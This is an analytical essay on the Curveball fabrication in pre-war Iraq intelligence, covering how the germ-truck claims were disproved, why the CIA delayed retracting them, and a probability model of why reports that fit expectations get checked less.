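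The best evidence for the critics is in the commission's own report. The intelligence officer responsible for the Near East described a "zeitgeist" formed partly by analysts' growing conviction that war was inevitable. A participant from the Department of Energy denied any political pressure on the estimate's nuclear section, but said his department "did not want to come out before the war and say" Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. WINPAC's working-level analysts said managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others.

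Such conformity extended beyond Iraq and WINPAC. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, as did 23 percent of analysts across the CIA's analytical directorate.

The inquiries and their critics were partly answering different questions. Asking analysts whether they changed a judgment under pressure is a good way to find those who gave in against their own beliefs. It cannot detect an analyst who already believed in the trucks and became less inclined to look for contrary evidence because war was approaching, or an operations officer who decided that a warning was not worth passing on.

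WINPAC accepted Curveball's story in early 2000, and the agencies raised their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons that December. Both happened before Bush took office, so his administration's wish for war cannot have caused them. That wish more plausibly explains why the caveats disappeared in 2002 and 2003 and why the deputy chief did not act on the doctor's e-mail.

The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* argues that the campaign for war came before the intelligence that was supposed to justify it. The order of the documents gives this some support, since the White House requested a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, about four months before the agencies began the estimate. The Senate committee later found that CIA reporting partly supported officials' public statements, but that the statements went further than the reporting.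 The committee's Republican minority disputed this.

### Whether the war depended on Curveball

Curveball was the main reason the agencies said that Iraq had biological weapons. Without him, they would probably have gone back to saying that it could have them, since the rest of the biological case consisted mostly of missing records and factories with legitimate uses. They would also have been less sure about chemical weapons. But the claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, including those about its purchases of aluminium tubes, did not depend on him. Bob Drogin, who investigated the case for the Los Angeles Times, subtitled his 2007 book *Spies, Lies, and the Con Man Who Caused a War*, which goes further than the evidence supports.

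It is much less clear that his story influenced the president's decision. Thomas (2007), in *Tenet Spills Some Secrets*, reads Tenet's memoir as a sign that removing Saddam Hussein was high on Bush's agenda from the start of his presidency. Kniazkov (2006), in *CIA Warned Bush Of No WMD In Iraq*, reported that Drumheller said White House officials had dismissed intelligence that Iraq had no such weapons, telling the CIA they were "no longer interested" because they had already set their policy. If this is true, exposing Curveball would hardly have stopped them, but it rests on Drumheller's word. The deputy chief's remark that war was coming regardless is even weaker evidence, because he got the idea from a newspaper.

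Some evidence also suggests that Bush cared about the quality of the case. RFE/RL's *New Book Contradicts CIA Director's Intelligence* (2004) reports that a book published that year described him as sceptical of the weapons evidence when Tenet found it convincing. His scepticism alone does not show whether he was undecided or had already decided and needed better evidence to persuade others.

Curveball may have mattered more to the people whose support Bush wanted. Congress received the estimate days before it voted to authorise force, and Prados calls Powell's speech the administration's most powerful public argument for war. No one can say how many votes or minds would have changed if the agencies had admitted that they did not know whether Iraq had biological weapons. The effect would also have depended on when they admitted it. A formal warning after the lunch with the German representative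 might have reached Congress before the vote. When the doctor wrote his e-mail, a warning could still have changed Powell's speech, but Congress had authorised the war almost four months earlier.

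## How the story was disproved and why withdrawal took a year

Three days after Powell's speech, UN weapons inspectors searched Djerf al-Nadaf, the only site where Curveball claimed to have worked on a germ truck. The building did not match his description. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, fifteen months later.

### UN inspectors at the sites

The search on February 8, 2003, lasted three and a half hours. According to the Los Angeles Times, the warehouse was locked, so Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist from Boston, stood on a UN vehicle, pulled open a metal flap in the wall and crawled in over a huge pile of corn. He took samples from the floor, the wall and a discarded shower basin, and tested them that afternoon for the DNA of bacteria and viruses. If germs had killed 12 people there in 1998, some trace might have remained, but he found none. A British inspector looked for the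 entrances Curveball had described at both ends of the building. He found no garage doors, and a solid six-foot wall surrounded most of the warehouse.

The negative samples were weak evidence against the story, because someone could have cleaned the building in the years since the supposed accident. The missing doors were much harder to explain. Analysts had earlier suggested that the wall was a decoy to fool satellites, but inspectors had stood beside it and seen that the building had no entrance for trucks behind it.

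UN teams also searched the other sites Curveball had named, questioning managers, seizing documents and using ground-penetrating radar. The IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear agency, reported that a biological team inspected Djerf al-Nadaf in late February. An Iraqi account circulated by the United Nations (2003) describes six inspectors flying by helicopter to a seed plant at Huwayjah, where they asked about its history and its trucks. The visit was fortunate, because within months of the invasion looters completely destroyed the Huwayjah site Curveball had named.

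On March 7 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that the searches had found "no evidence" of mobile biological plants. The invasion began two weeks later. American agencies did not change their judgments about Iraq's biological weapons in the meantime, and they gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence no assessments of what the UN's biological inspections had found.

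Powell's speech had sent Iraqi officials searching the country for trailers too, according to a former CIA official who helped to interrogate them after the war. "They were terrified that this was real, and they couldn't explain it," the former official said.

### Two trailers in northern Iraq

In late April 2003 Kurdish forces seized a trailer fitted with a steel vessel, water tanks, pumps and gas cylinders. American troops found a second, less complete trailer in early May at the al-Kindi research centre in Mosul. Officials there said the trailers made hydrogen for the weather balloons that artillery units use.

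An American field team examined the first trailer and thought it could support limited biological production, but did not rule out a chemical or industrial use. A joint American and British task force was more confident and judged it "probably the latest generation" of the reported germ trailers. Three CIA analysts inspected the trailers in mid-May and agreed. One later told the Senate committee that they had relied on the task force's analysis and on "the similarity to the CURVE BALL reporting".

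The CIA and the DIA announced their conclusion on May 28. The CIA's six-page public paper, *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), called the trailers the "strongest evidence to date" that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons programme. A day later President Bush told a Polish television reporter, "We found the weapons of mass destruction."

Curveball had helped the CIA reach this conclusion. When he saw photographs of the first trailer among pictures of unrelated equipment, he identified it as a mobile plant like the one he had described. He said he had not worked on these trailers, but pointed out components like those he said he had installed at Djerf al-Nadaf. The CIA listed his identification as evidence.

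A chemical engineer could have picked out a trailer carrying a tank and pipes without ever having seen one, even though the photographs were sensibly mixed with others. Curveball also knew what his trucks were supposed to look like, and Powell had shown drawings of them publicly in February.

This was circular reasoning. Analysts took the trailers for weapons plants largely because they resembled Curveball's description, then treated them as proof that he was right. His recognition of the photographs was not independent evidence, because analysts still had only his word that he had ever built such a plant. Broad (2003) reported in the New York Times that an American official told reporters the government's confidence came mainly from the similarity between Iraqi sources' testimony and the equipment.

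The first laboratory samples were negative for five standard biological agents and for the media used to grow them. The CIA wrote that it had expected this, since the Iraqis had probably decontaminated the trailer, and that it was still confident in its judgment "because of the source's description, equipment, and design". It called hydrogen production a plausible "cover story". It interpreted differences from Curveball's account, such as three pumps instead of 18, as design improvements. It supposed that essential equipment missing from both trailers was on others that nobody had found.

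The CIA had some better arguments. The samples contained chemicals that did not seem to fit hydrogen production, and the trailer was larger than the generators armies normally use for balloons. Employees of the factory that made the steel vessels also said it had made seven in 1997, the same number as Curveball's mobile plants. The match deserved an explanation, but it supported Curveball's account only if the vessels were fermenters, which was still in dispute.

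The paper listed three other sources in support of Curveball. One was Mohammad Harith, a defector from Iraqi intelligence whom Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator a year earlier. Another was the man who had described units on trailers and railway cars. According to the CIA, he had said they were for making single-cell protein but admitted that they could also produce biological agents. The British informant of 2002 had told almost the same story, which makes it more likely that they were the same man.

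### What the engineers found

On May 27, the day before the CIA published its paper, a team led by the DIA sent out a very different assessment, concluding that the trailers "could not be used as a transportable biological production system" as they stood. Nine technical experts had spent two days examining the trailers and traced the electrical system of the more complete one wire by wire. Their full analysis appeared in June in the Jefferson Project's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003).

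A fermenter has to be sterile, or stray microbes will overrun the culture, but the trailer had no effective way to sterilise its vessel. It also had no stirrer, no window for watching the liquid and no ports for the probes that monitor a culture.

The system for collecting gas fitted even less well. The CIA thought it was meant to hide the exhaust from fermentation. But the engineers calculated that growing an oxygen-using culture for 24 hours would fill about 160 gas cylinders, and the trailer held five. The crew would have had to change all five every 45 minutes and bring another truck to carry them. A gas-producing chemical reaction made much more sense, since one batch would fill the five cylinders in two to seven hours. The engineers found that the trailer could make hydrogen, though with a substantial risk of explosion.

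A CIA scientist on the team e-mailed the summary to colleagues, and officials discussed it at meetings that CIA managers attended. On June 6 the CIA told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that its judgment had not changed and that it had considered the team's findings before publishing. It quoted a milder version of those findings, which said the trailers were not "suitable for efficient BW agent production". It also told Rice that the dissenting experts had found no credible alternative use for the trailers, although they had written that the trailers could make hydrogen. The CIA supplied two pages of arguments to use with the press.

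The State Department's intelligence bureau objected to the CIA's claim within days, according to Prados. The DIA then ordered a classified review in which only one of 15 analysts held to the original finding, and that analyst had helped write the paper. But the DIA did not formally share the engineers' report with other agencies until 2004.

The Iraq Survey Group settled the matter that year. Its specialists listed 11 features that a fermenter needs and the trailer lacked. Adding ten of them would have required major changes. Even a working fermenter of that size could have made only about 100 litres of concentrated agent a week, too little to fill one missile warhead. The specialists also reported aluminium hydroxide in the bottom of the vessel, which is left over when hydrogen is made from aluminium powder, water and caustic soda. The CIA had also noticed caustic in the vessel, but had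 suggested the Iraqis might have used it to remove evidence of germs.

The group also obtained the contract for the trailers and records of their testing, including complaints from the Republican Guard's artillery that the trailer was too bulky and not rugged enough. Al-Kindi had listed a hydrogen "production station" in its December 2002 declaration, although the CIA had argued that Iraq never declared the equipment to the United Nations.

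The Iraq Survey Group thought the documents' level of detail would have been extremely difficult to fabricate. Detail had been a poor reason to believe Curveball, but investigators could compare these documents with the trailers. For example, one letter asked for more time because a vessel had arrived late, which matched a pause in work on the second trailer.

### Curveball's record in Iraq

Identifying the two trailers as hydrogen generators did not by itself disprove Curveball's story, because he had never claimed to have built them. Investigators also had to examine the sites he had named and his past.

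The group visited Djerf al-Nadaf six times. The ends of the warehouse were continuous sheet metal, with no sign that anyone had cut doors into them and later closed them up. The group acknowledged that later alterations to the warehouse might have concealed other changes. It also acknowledged that some of the Iraqis who denied that germ trucks existed were evasive, so the denials alone did not prove much.

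The group also heard new rumours after the invasion. A former senior army officer said his nephew had told him that Iraq had "portable biological factories or laboratories". When investigators found the nephew, he said he knew nothing about mobile production and had only hearsay about officials moving equipment to evade inspectors.

Better evidence came from a CIA-led unit that investigated Curveball himself. Its leader, whom the Los Angeles Times identified only as Jerry, was a WINPAC analyst who had championed Curveball before the war. The unit found Curveball's personnel file in a government storeroom. The file showed that the design centre had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. His supervisors, friends and relatives confirmed this, and the men he had named as the project's designers did not know who he was.

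The BND had said it kept Americans away from Curveball because he hated them. Jerry also visited Curveball's parents in Baghdad and said he understood that their son did not like Americans. His mother looked shocked. "No, no! He loves Americans," she said, and showed Jerry a bedroom full of posters of American rock stars.

Relatives said Curveball had been abroad for long periods between 1995 and 1999. By January 2004 the CIA had obtained travel records confirming that he was not in Iraq at the time of the supposed accident in 1998. The records disproved the eyewitness account Powell had given the Security Council, but did not necessarily contradict what Curveball told the Germans, who said he had reported the accident only as a rumour. His dismissal was more damaging because it undermined his claim to have worked on the trucks at all.

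### The interview of March 2004

The BND finally let the CIA question Curveball in mid-March 2004, at its headquarters in Pullach, near Munich. The CIA sent an officer who spoke fluent German and was known for his skill with reluctant sources. The officer met Curveball alone, went through his statements with him and showed him satellite images of the sites.

Curveball could not or would not explain the wall. When the officer challenged him, he mumbled that he did not know, or suggested that the officer was wrong or that somebody had doctored the photograph. But UN inspectors and the Iraq Survey Group had both seen the wall in person. The officer phoned Tyler Drumheller each night, and Drumheller recalled the officer saying after the first week, "This guy is lying." Curveball never confessed, but he eventually stopped talking.

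The WMD Commission reported that Curveball's general demeanour also counted against him with the CIA. This was weak evidence, because an honest man may behave strangely under hostile questioning. His failure to explain the wall was much stronger evidence. Foreign services had pointed out the same problem in 2001, and a skilled officer needed about a week with him to establish that he could not explain it.

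### Why the CIA waited

By the end of October 2003, Jerry's team had told David Kay, the head of the Iraq Survey Group, that Curveball's reporting was "all false". Kay said he told CIA director George Tenet in December that Curveball was a liar, and CIA officials confirmed the conversation. According to Prados, Tenet denies learning of any discrepancies before early 2004. The travel records convinced most of the remaining analysts in January, and Tenet received a briefing on February 4, three months before the recall.

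The CIA's Inspector General, who reviewed WINPAC's performance, gave three reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work, the CIA was still trying to meet Curveball, and WINPAC's managers were struggling to reconcile analysts who strongly disagreed about him. The managers did not want to disavow Curveball and then discover that his story was true.

The CIA had some reason to wait before withdrawing the claim, because the investigation was still under way. In *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, Kay (2003) told Congress that October that his group's findings were "a snapshot" of continuing work. But the CIA demanded far more certainty before withdrawing the claim than it had before making it. It had published its paper on the trailers in May 2003, about a month after the first one turned up.

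Managers could also have warned readers that the source was in serious doubt without fully recalling the reports. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the CIA had advised President Bush in the autumn of 2003 of "problems with the sourcing" on biological weapons. If so, the CIA left the reports in circulation for at least another five months after telling the president about the problems.

WINPAC's analysts gave the commission a less flattering explanation, saying that managers worried about how a retreat would look to the "Seventh Floor", where the CIA's leaders work, and to "downtown", presumably the White House. This is compatible with the Inspector General's account, since a manager who dreads admitting a mistake is more likely to favor waiting for more evidence.

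Tracing and recalling all of Curveball's reports took more than a month after the interview. The CIA said in its May 2004 notice that Curveball had lost his access in 1995 and "appears to be fabricating in this stream of reporting". In an assessment of May 26, the CIA stated more directly that he had lied. The CIA and DIA notified Congress on June 7.

Even then the correction was incomplete. By March 2005 WINPAC had not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme, although the CIA had met Curveball a year earlier and the Iraq Survey Group had finished its report. The paper on the trailers was still on the CIA's website in 2006. A spokesman had said it was part of the historical record.

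### What happened to the dissenters

Kay described Jerry and a colleague as "true believers" who knew every detail in Curveball's file. When they realised the story was false, they broke off their work in Iraq and took a military flight to Washington to tell the CIA. They had little to gain from exposing Curveball, which should have made their conclusion more persuasive.

Instead, Jerry's office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves" and being "biased". Jerry told the commission that WINPAC later asked him to leave. Analysts said that a colleague who pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons in late 2003 also had to leave.

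These accounts come mainly from the analysts, and Jerry's former supervisor said she could not speak to the press. But others described similar treatment. Michael Scheuer, another CIA analyst, said Jerry had become "kind of a nonperson" and was under tremendous pressure to keep quiet, and a CIA spokeswoman confirmed the account. Kay said that after he told Tenet about Curveball, the agency gave him a windowless office without a working telephone. Two foreign biological weapons experts, Hamish Killip of Britain and Rod Barton of Australia, resigned in protest at the CIA's refusal to admit its error.

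The commission concluded that WINPAC had "actively discouraged analysts from investigating errors". A former Pentagon official who had worked on the commission's inquiry thought this showed "how profoundly resistant to recognizing mistakes the CIA culture was" more than it showed a cover-up.

### Why Curveball lied

The CIA found no sign that any exile group or other organisation had directed Curveball, and a BND supervisor said Curveball had very little contact with the brother who had been Chalabi's bodyguard. The CIA concluded that Curveball had lied to obtain permanent asylum.

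Curveball did not accept this. He admitted nothing in the March 2004 interview, and in 2005 a BND analyst said, "He is convinced his story is true." In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein's regime.

He may well have hated the regime, but his earlier denials are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Saddam had already fallen when the CIA questioned Curveball, so he no longer needed the lie if he had told it only to overthrow the government. His denials make more sense if he had lied to stay in Germany, especially since the BND was still providing his flat and income. A former British official guessed that Curveball was terrified that his visa scam would come out and that his lies would start a war, which fits the Germans' description of him as moody and evasive.

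Wanting to overthrow a dictator was also a more flattering motive to give a newspaper than wanting a residence permit. Curveball had been a German citizen for about three years when he gave it.

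## Why a report that fits expectations is checked less

Before the war, analysts came across several signs that Curveball was unreliable and explained each one away. His story matched what they already expected, so they doubted the warning signs more than the story. It is common, and often sensible, to check expected reports less. A report that it rained in London yesterday needs less checking than a report that it snowed in Cairo. A small probability model shows how much more we can trust a report because it fits our expectations, and where this reasoning goes wrong.

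### What one report should change

Suppose an analyst gives the claim that Iraq has germ trucks a probability of *h* before the next report arrives. This is her prior. She thinks an informant is reliable with probability *r*, whether or not the trucks exist. A reliable informant reports the trucks if and only if they exist. An unreliable informant knows nothing about them and reports them with probability *q* either way.

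The informant now reports the trucks. Either he is reliable and the trucks exist, which has a probability of *hr*, or he is unreliable and said it anyway, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing *hr* by the sum of the two gives the chance that he is reliable:

P(reliable) = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

An unreliable informant will also be right by luck a fraction *h* of the time. The chance that the trucks exist is therefore:

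P(claim) = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

A believer might have a prior of 0.8 and set both *r* and *q* at 0.5. In 100 such cases, 50 informants would be reliable, and 40 of them would report trucks. Of the 50 unreliable informants, 25 would report trucks, and 20 of those would happen to be right. The believer would receive 65 reports of trucks, of which 40 came from reliable informants and 60 were true. After one such report, she should put the probability that the informant is reliable at 0.62 and the probability that the claim is true at 0.92. A doubter with a prior of 0.1 and the same *r* and *q* should put them at 0.17 and 0.25.

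For both of them, the report has tripled the odds that the claim is true, from 4:1 to 12:1 for the believer and from 1:9 to 1:3 for the doubter. They started with the same opinion of the man, but the believer now trusts him more and the doubter trusts him much less.

People with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without being biased. In an example from Jern et al. (2014), two doctors who suspect different diseases see the same test result showing high cholesterol, and each becomes surer of their own diagnosis. MacCoun (1998), a review of how people interpret research, also allows that some unequal treatment of evidence is consistent with good reasoning.

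People seem to judge a source partly by how expected its claims are. Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues (2018) analysed this formally and tested it with simulated messages. Participants changed their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was, and gave less weight to claims from sources they thought unreliable.

In this model, a report raises trust in its source only if the probability that the claim is true (*h*) is greater than the probability that an unreliable source would make it (*q*).

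### Counting the fit twice

After one report, the believer's figures of 0.92 for the claim and 0.62 for the informant already include the full effect of the report's plausibility. If she then reasons that the informant has turned out to be a good source, so his report deserves more weight than she first gave it, she counts the same report twice. Putting 0.92 and 0.62 back into the formulas gives her 0.98 for the claim and 0.75 for the informant. Her doubt about the trucks falls from 8 percent to 2 percent, although he has told her nothing new.

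The Defense HUMINT Service made this mistake easy by treating a source as valid if analysts found his information credible. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, warned that this is circular, because analysts trust the source when his information fits prevailing views, then trust the information more because they consider the source reliable.

Analysts can also reason in a circle when the evidence doesn't depend on an informant who may be lying. Jervis calls this "bootstrapping". An analyst reads an ambiguous fact as fitting her view because the view is plausible, then counts the fact as independent evidence for it. For example, Iraqi officials admitted that they had considered making germs in trucks and rejected the idea. Jervis thinks the admission impressed analysts only because they already expected Iraq to be doing it.

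### Informants who learn what to say

The value of *q* depends on what a fabricator would say to this listener. A fabricator who guesses at random might mention trucks half the time. One who knows that inspectors have been looking for trucks, or who can tell from the questions what interests his interviewers, may mention them every time. In that case *q* is 1, and the believer's trust in the informant should fall from 0.50 to 0.44, even though he has told her what she expected.

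The table gives the results for both analysts. The last row is for a believer who starts with little trust in the informant, perhaps because the informant is a stranger in a refugee camp where people often exaggerate.

| Analyst and informant | Trust in the informant, before and after | Probability of the claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Believer, fabricator mentions trucks half the time | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.80 → 0.92 |
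| Doubter, fabricator mentions trucks half the time | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.10 → 0.25 |
| Believer, fabricator always mentions trucks | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Doubter, fabricator always mentions trucks | 0.50 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Believer with little trust, fabricator always mentions trucks | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.82 |

The probability of the claim still rises a little in every row, because the informant may be telling the truth. But a believer who assumes that *q* is 0.5 when it is really 1 will trust the informant more when she should trust him less. She can discover her error only by finding out what the informant had heard and what his interviewers asked him, since a lie adapted to expectations may contain the same words as a true account.

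Interviewers can keep *q* low by not revealing what they suspect. Jervis reports that when British intelligence received early hints of a new German weapon during the Second World War, it asked other agents neutrally worded questions. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information on Iraq's weapons, apparently without this precaution. Curveball's last report had already been sent, so the instruction did not affect him, but it may have affected the informants who seemed to confirm his story.

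A source may also adapt its reports to its audience's expectations because it benefits from doing so. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled news outlets whose customers cannot directly judge their quality. Customers infer that an outlet is better when its reports match what they already believed, so outlets slant their reports towards those beliefs to build a reputation for quality. Although the customers are reasoning correctly, the slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

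An informant whose flat and income depend on his interviewers has a similar incentive to tell them what they expect. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that news outlets slant their reports less when customers get independent evidence of the truth. Readers can soon check an election forecast, for example, against the result. Curveball's interviewers had very little such evidence until 2003, because the inspectors had left Iraq before he began to talk.

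### Repeated and borrowed reports

Suppose an analyst has no opinion about the trucks and starts at a probability of 0.5. Three informants, each with *r* and *q* at 0.5, independently report them. Each report triples the odds, so even odds become 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If a single informant tells the same story three times, the probability rises to 0.75 after his first report and stays there. It would still be 0.75 after a hundred reports, roughly the number Curveball supplied.

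This assumes that an unreliable informant sticks to his story. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, analysed how to confirm a hypothesis with instruments that may not work, including by repeating a measurement with the same instrument. In their model, an unreliable instrument answers at random each time and will probably contradict itself before long, so repetition is informative. With the same starting figures, three positive results from one instrument that may be unreliable give a probability of 0.90.

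Hartmann and Bovens (2001) also showed that one instrument can sometimes provide more confirmation than several independent ones. Suppose *h* is 0.5 and both *r* and *q* are 0.2. Two positive results from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.88, compared with 0.84 for one positive result from each of two instruments. A broken instrument would rarely give a positive result twice, so a repeated positive result is good evidence that the instrument works. A single positive result from each of two instruments is weaker evidence that either one works.

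This mathematics is correct, but it doesn't support counting each of Curveball's reports as further evidence. Claveau objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable sources need not behave at random. A skilled liar, for example, remembers his earlier claims and repeats them.

Claveau also criticises Bovens and Hartmann for considering only full independence and full dependence, since many real sources fall in between. Suppose there is an even chance that a second informant is repeating the first rather than reporting independently. If an analyst initially gives a claim a probability of 0.5, and one informant's report raises it to 0.75, a second report from this informant raises it to 0.81. A fully independent second report would raise it to 0.90. A moderate suspicion of copying therefore removes more than half of what the second report would have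 added. Analysts had reason to suspect copying in reports of mobile laboratories, since the idea had circulated among inspectors and exiles for years.

### Checking only the surprises

Analysts cannot check every report, so they have to choose which ones to check. Suppose an office receives 100 reports that fit its expectations and 100 that do not, and 20 in each group are false. Its analysts check 10 percent of the reports that fit and 90 percent of those that do not, and every check reveals the truth. They catch 2 of the false reports that fit and 18 of those that do not. Of the 20 false reports they miss, 18 fit their expectations.

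Every check in this example was honest and accurate, but the office's files still became misleading. After the analysts discard the errors they found, the files hold 98 reports that fit the office's view and 82 that do not. A new colleague who reads them will see more support for that view than the original set of reports gave, and may check fitting reports even less.

The office could reply that surprising reports are more likely to be false, which is true if its expectations are sound. Suppose the believer's prior of 0.8 is exactly right, every informant now says either that there are trucks or that there are none, and unreliable informants choose at random. Of 100 reports, informants will say there are trucks in 65, and 5 of those will be false. They will deny it in the other 35, and 20 of those will be false. A denial is much more likely to be false, so an analyst with little time should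 check denials first. But if she checks 10 percent of the reports of trucks and 90 percent of the denials, she will miss on average 4.5 false reports of trucks and 2 false denials. About seven in ten of the errors she misses will therefore be false reports of trucks.

Checking surprises first is therefore a defensible way to use limited time, as long as analysts remember that nobody has checked most of the reports that fit expectations. They go wrong when they treat an unchecked report as one that has passed a check. Scientists have a norm that guards against this mistake, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "organized skepticism", and it applies to expected findings as well as surprising ones. As MacCoun describes it, a scientific community should strictly scrutinize new findings through peer review, replication and the testing of rival hypotheses.

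### What people do in experiments

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. In a well-known experiment on how people judge evidence, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. They read each study's results first, then its methods, some criticisms and the replies. The two studies used different research methods, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result, so that if each side preferred the study that agreed with it, a better method could not be the explanation.

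Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce the original ratings of how well the researchers had done each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave −2.1 to the first and −0.3 to the second. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and found the same pattern. Supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.24 points higher than the other, and for opponents the difference was 2.81 points.

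The original students also seemed to reject unwelcome findings only after reading the details. When opponents of the death penalty saw only the result of the study that found deterrence, they reported moving 0.4 points towards the death penalty. After reading the methods and criticisms, they reported moving 0.9 points away from it. This would fit the idea that people accept a finding provisionally until they have grounds to criticise it. However, in the repeat experiment opponents reported moving slightly away from the death penalty after seeing the result alone, so the original shift towards it may have been a fluke.

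Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides apart, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed, and had no control group. Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, and both sides moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, similarly found that real polarisation is infrequent.

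People can be unfair to unwelcome evidence and still learn from it. Jerry, the CIA analyst who had championed Curveball, changed his mind once his unit found Curveball's personnel file. The failure to look for such a file earlier matters more as a result, because strong evidence might have persuaded even the believers.

Other experiments measured how much effort people put into checking. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had people turn over cards to learn about a student. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept looking for information that would let them say something nice about him, while people who disliked him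 stopped after a few cards.

Ditto and Lopez studied what people wanted to conclude, which is different from what they expected. The weapons analysts may not have wanted Iraq to have mobile biological weapons plants, at least in 2000. But an analyst who has defended a judgment for years usually wants it to be right, so over time wanting a conclusion and expecting it become hard to separate.

Scientific training does not remove the effect. Jonathan Koehler (1993) found that graduate students in science gave higher ratings to research reports that agreed with their beliefs, and a follow-up with practising scientists found the same. The students did not write especially harsh critiques of the reports they disagreed with. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when its result seems right, and become sceptical when it does not. Jern et al. count this among the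 cases where people's reasoning appears consistent with sound ways of revising beliefs, since a surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong.

Doebel and Hassani (2023) compared experts with beginners in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*. Undergraduates did not notice when experimental results were weak. Graduate students and faculty did, but they were also swayed more by their beliefs about the hypothesis. If this holds for weapons analysts too, their expertise helped them spot a badly designed fermenter but did not protect them from trusting a plausible report that fit their expectations.

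*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined studies in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that was either welcome or unwelcome to their side, and found evidence of similar bias in both groups. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three later experiments in which people's beliefs about a political topic affected their ratings of arguments more than the arguments' quality did.

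In one of the few experiments on intelligence analysts, Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner (1989) gave pairs of Army tactical analysts an initial account of a battlefield and then a series of reports. The analysts tended to become more confident in their first judgment, whichever it was, and gave more weight to reports that supported it. This experiment is closer to the Curveball case than those in which students read about the death penalty. But the exercise was short, while WINPAC's analysts had more than two years in which a colleague might have objected.

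Most laboratory tests of confirmation bias are even further from intelligence work. They typically use fewer than ten pieces of evidence, all equally clear and reliable, whereas analysts judge hundreds of items that vary in both respects. Having more evidence could weaken the bias, because more of it may contradict a mistaken view, but ambiguous items could strengthen the bias by leaving more room for interpretation. The experiments make it plausible that analysts checked Curveball's reports less closely because they fitted expectations, but cannot show how much difference this made.

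### Jervis's defence of the analysts

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had consulted for the CIA, thought most people who wrote about the Iraq failure assumed that the agencies' reasoning must have been poor because their answer was wrong. In his view the agencies made real errors, but their main conclusion was reasonable given what they knew. Saddam Hussein had sought banned weapons before and had used chemical ones. He still had money, skilled technicians and a network for buying equipment, and he had no other apparent reason to obstruct inspectors. Jervis believed that even flawless analysts "would and should have judged" that Saddam seemed to be pursuing every kind of banned weapon, but with much less certainty. He compared the evidence to a case strong enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction.

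Jervis also defends the use of expectations in general. In his speech to the UN, Colin Powell quoted intercepted orders to Iraqi bases to remove all traces of banned weapons. If American intelligence had intercepted the same words in Canada, analysts would rightly have drawn a very different conclusion. Scientists similarly throw out data that contradict a basic law, because they are confident that something went wrong in the experiment.

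Jervis has some good evidence that expectations shaped the agencies' judgments. The State Department's analysts correctly doubted that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger, but according to Jervis, they did so because the idea seemed implausible to them, not because they had read the evidence more carefully. The CIA also correctly doubted that Iraq and al-Qaeda were working closely together, because such ties did not fit its picture of how Saddam saw his interests.

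The administration pressed the agencies hard to endorse a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and they refused, but on weapons they gave it what it wanted. The analysts' expectations explain both judgments, while political pressure alone does not. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* criticises Jervis for holding the intelligence agencies responsible for the weapons failure, and argues that their mistakes cannot be blamed for the decision to invade. Jervis agrees about the invasion, and he suspects that the agencies did not reconsider in early 2003 because war was approaching. The disagreement is mostly about how much political pressure mattered before then.

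Finally, Jervis argues that the truth was too strange for anyone to have guessed, and that an analyst who had proposed it in 2002 would have convinced nobody. After the war, investigators concluded that Saddam had wanted to look as if he had banned weapons, partly to deter Iran, while trying to persuade the UN that he had none. Saddam also told an interrogator that he did not consider the United States an enemy.

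### How well the defence holds up

Jervis is right to warn against hindsight, because a sound method can give a wrong answer, and people who study only failures cannot tell how often the same method succeeds. His defence works well for the broad belief that Iraq was hiding something, which it was, but much less well for Curveball's claims.

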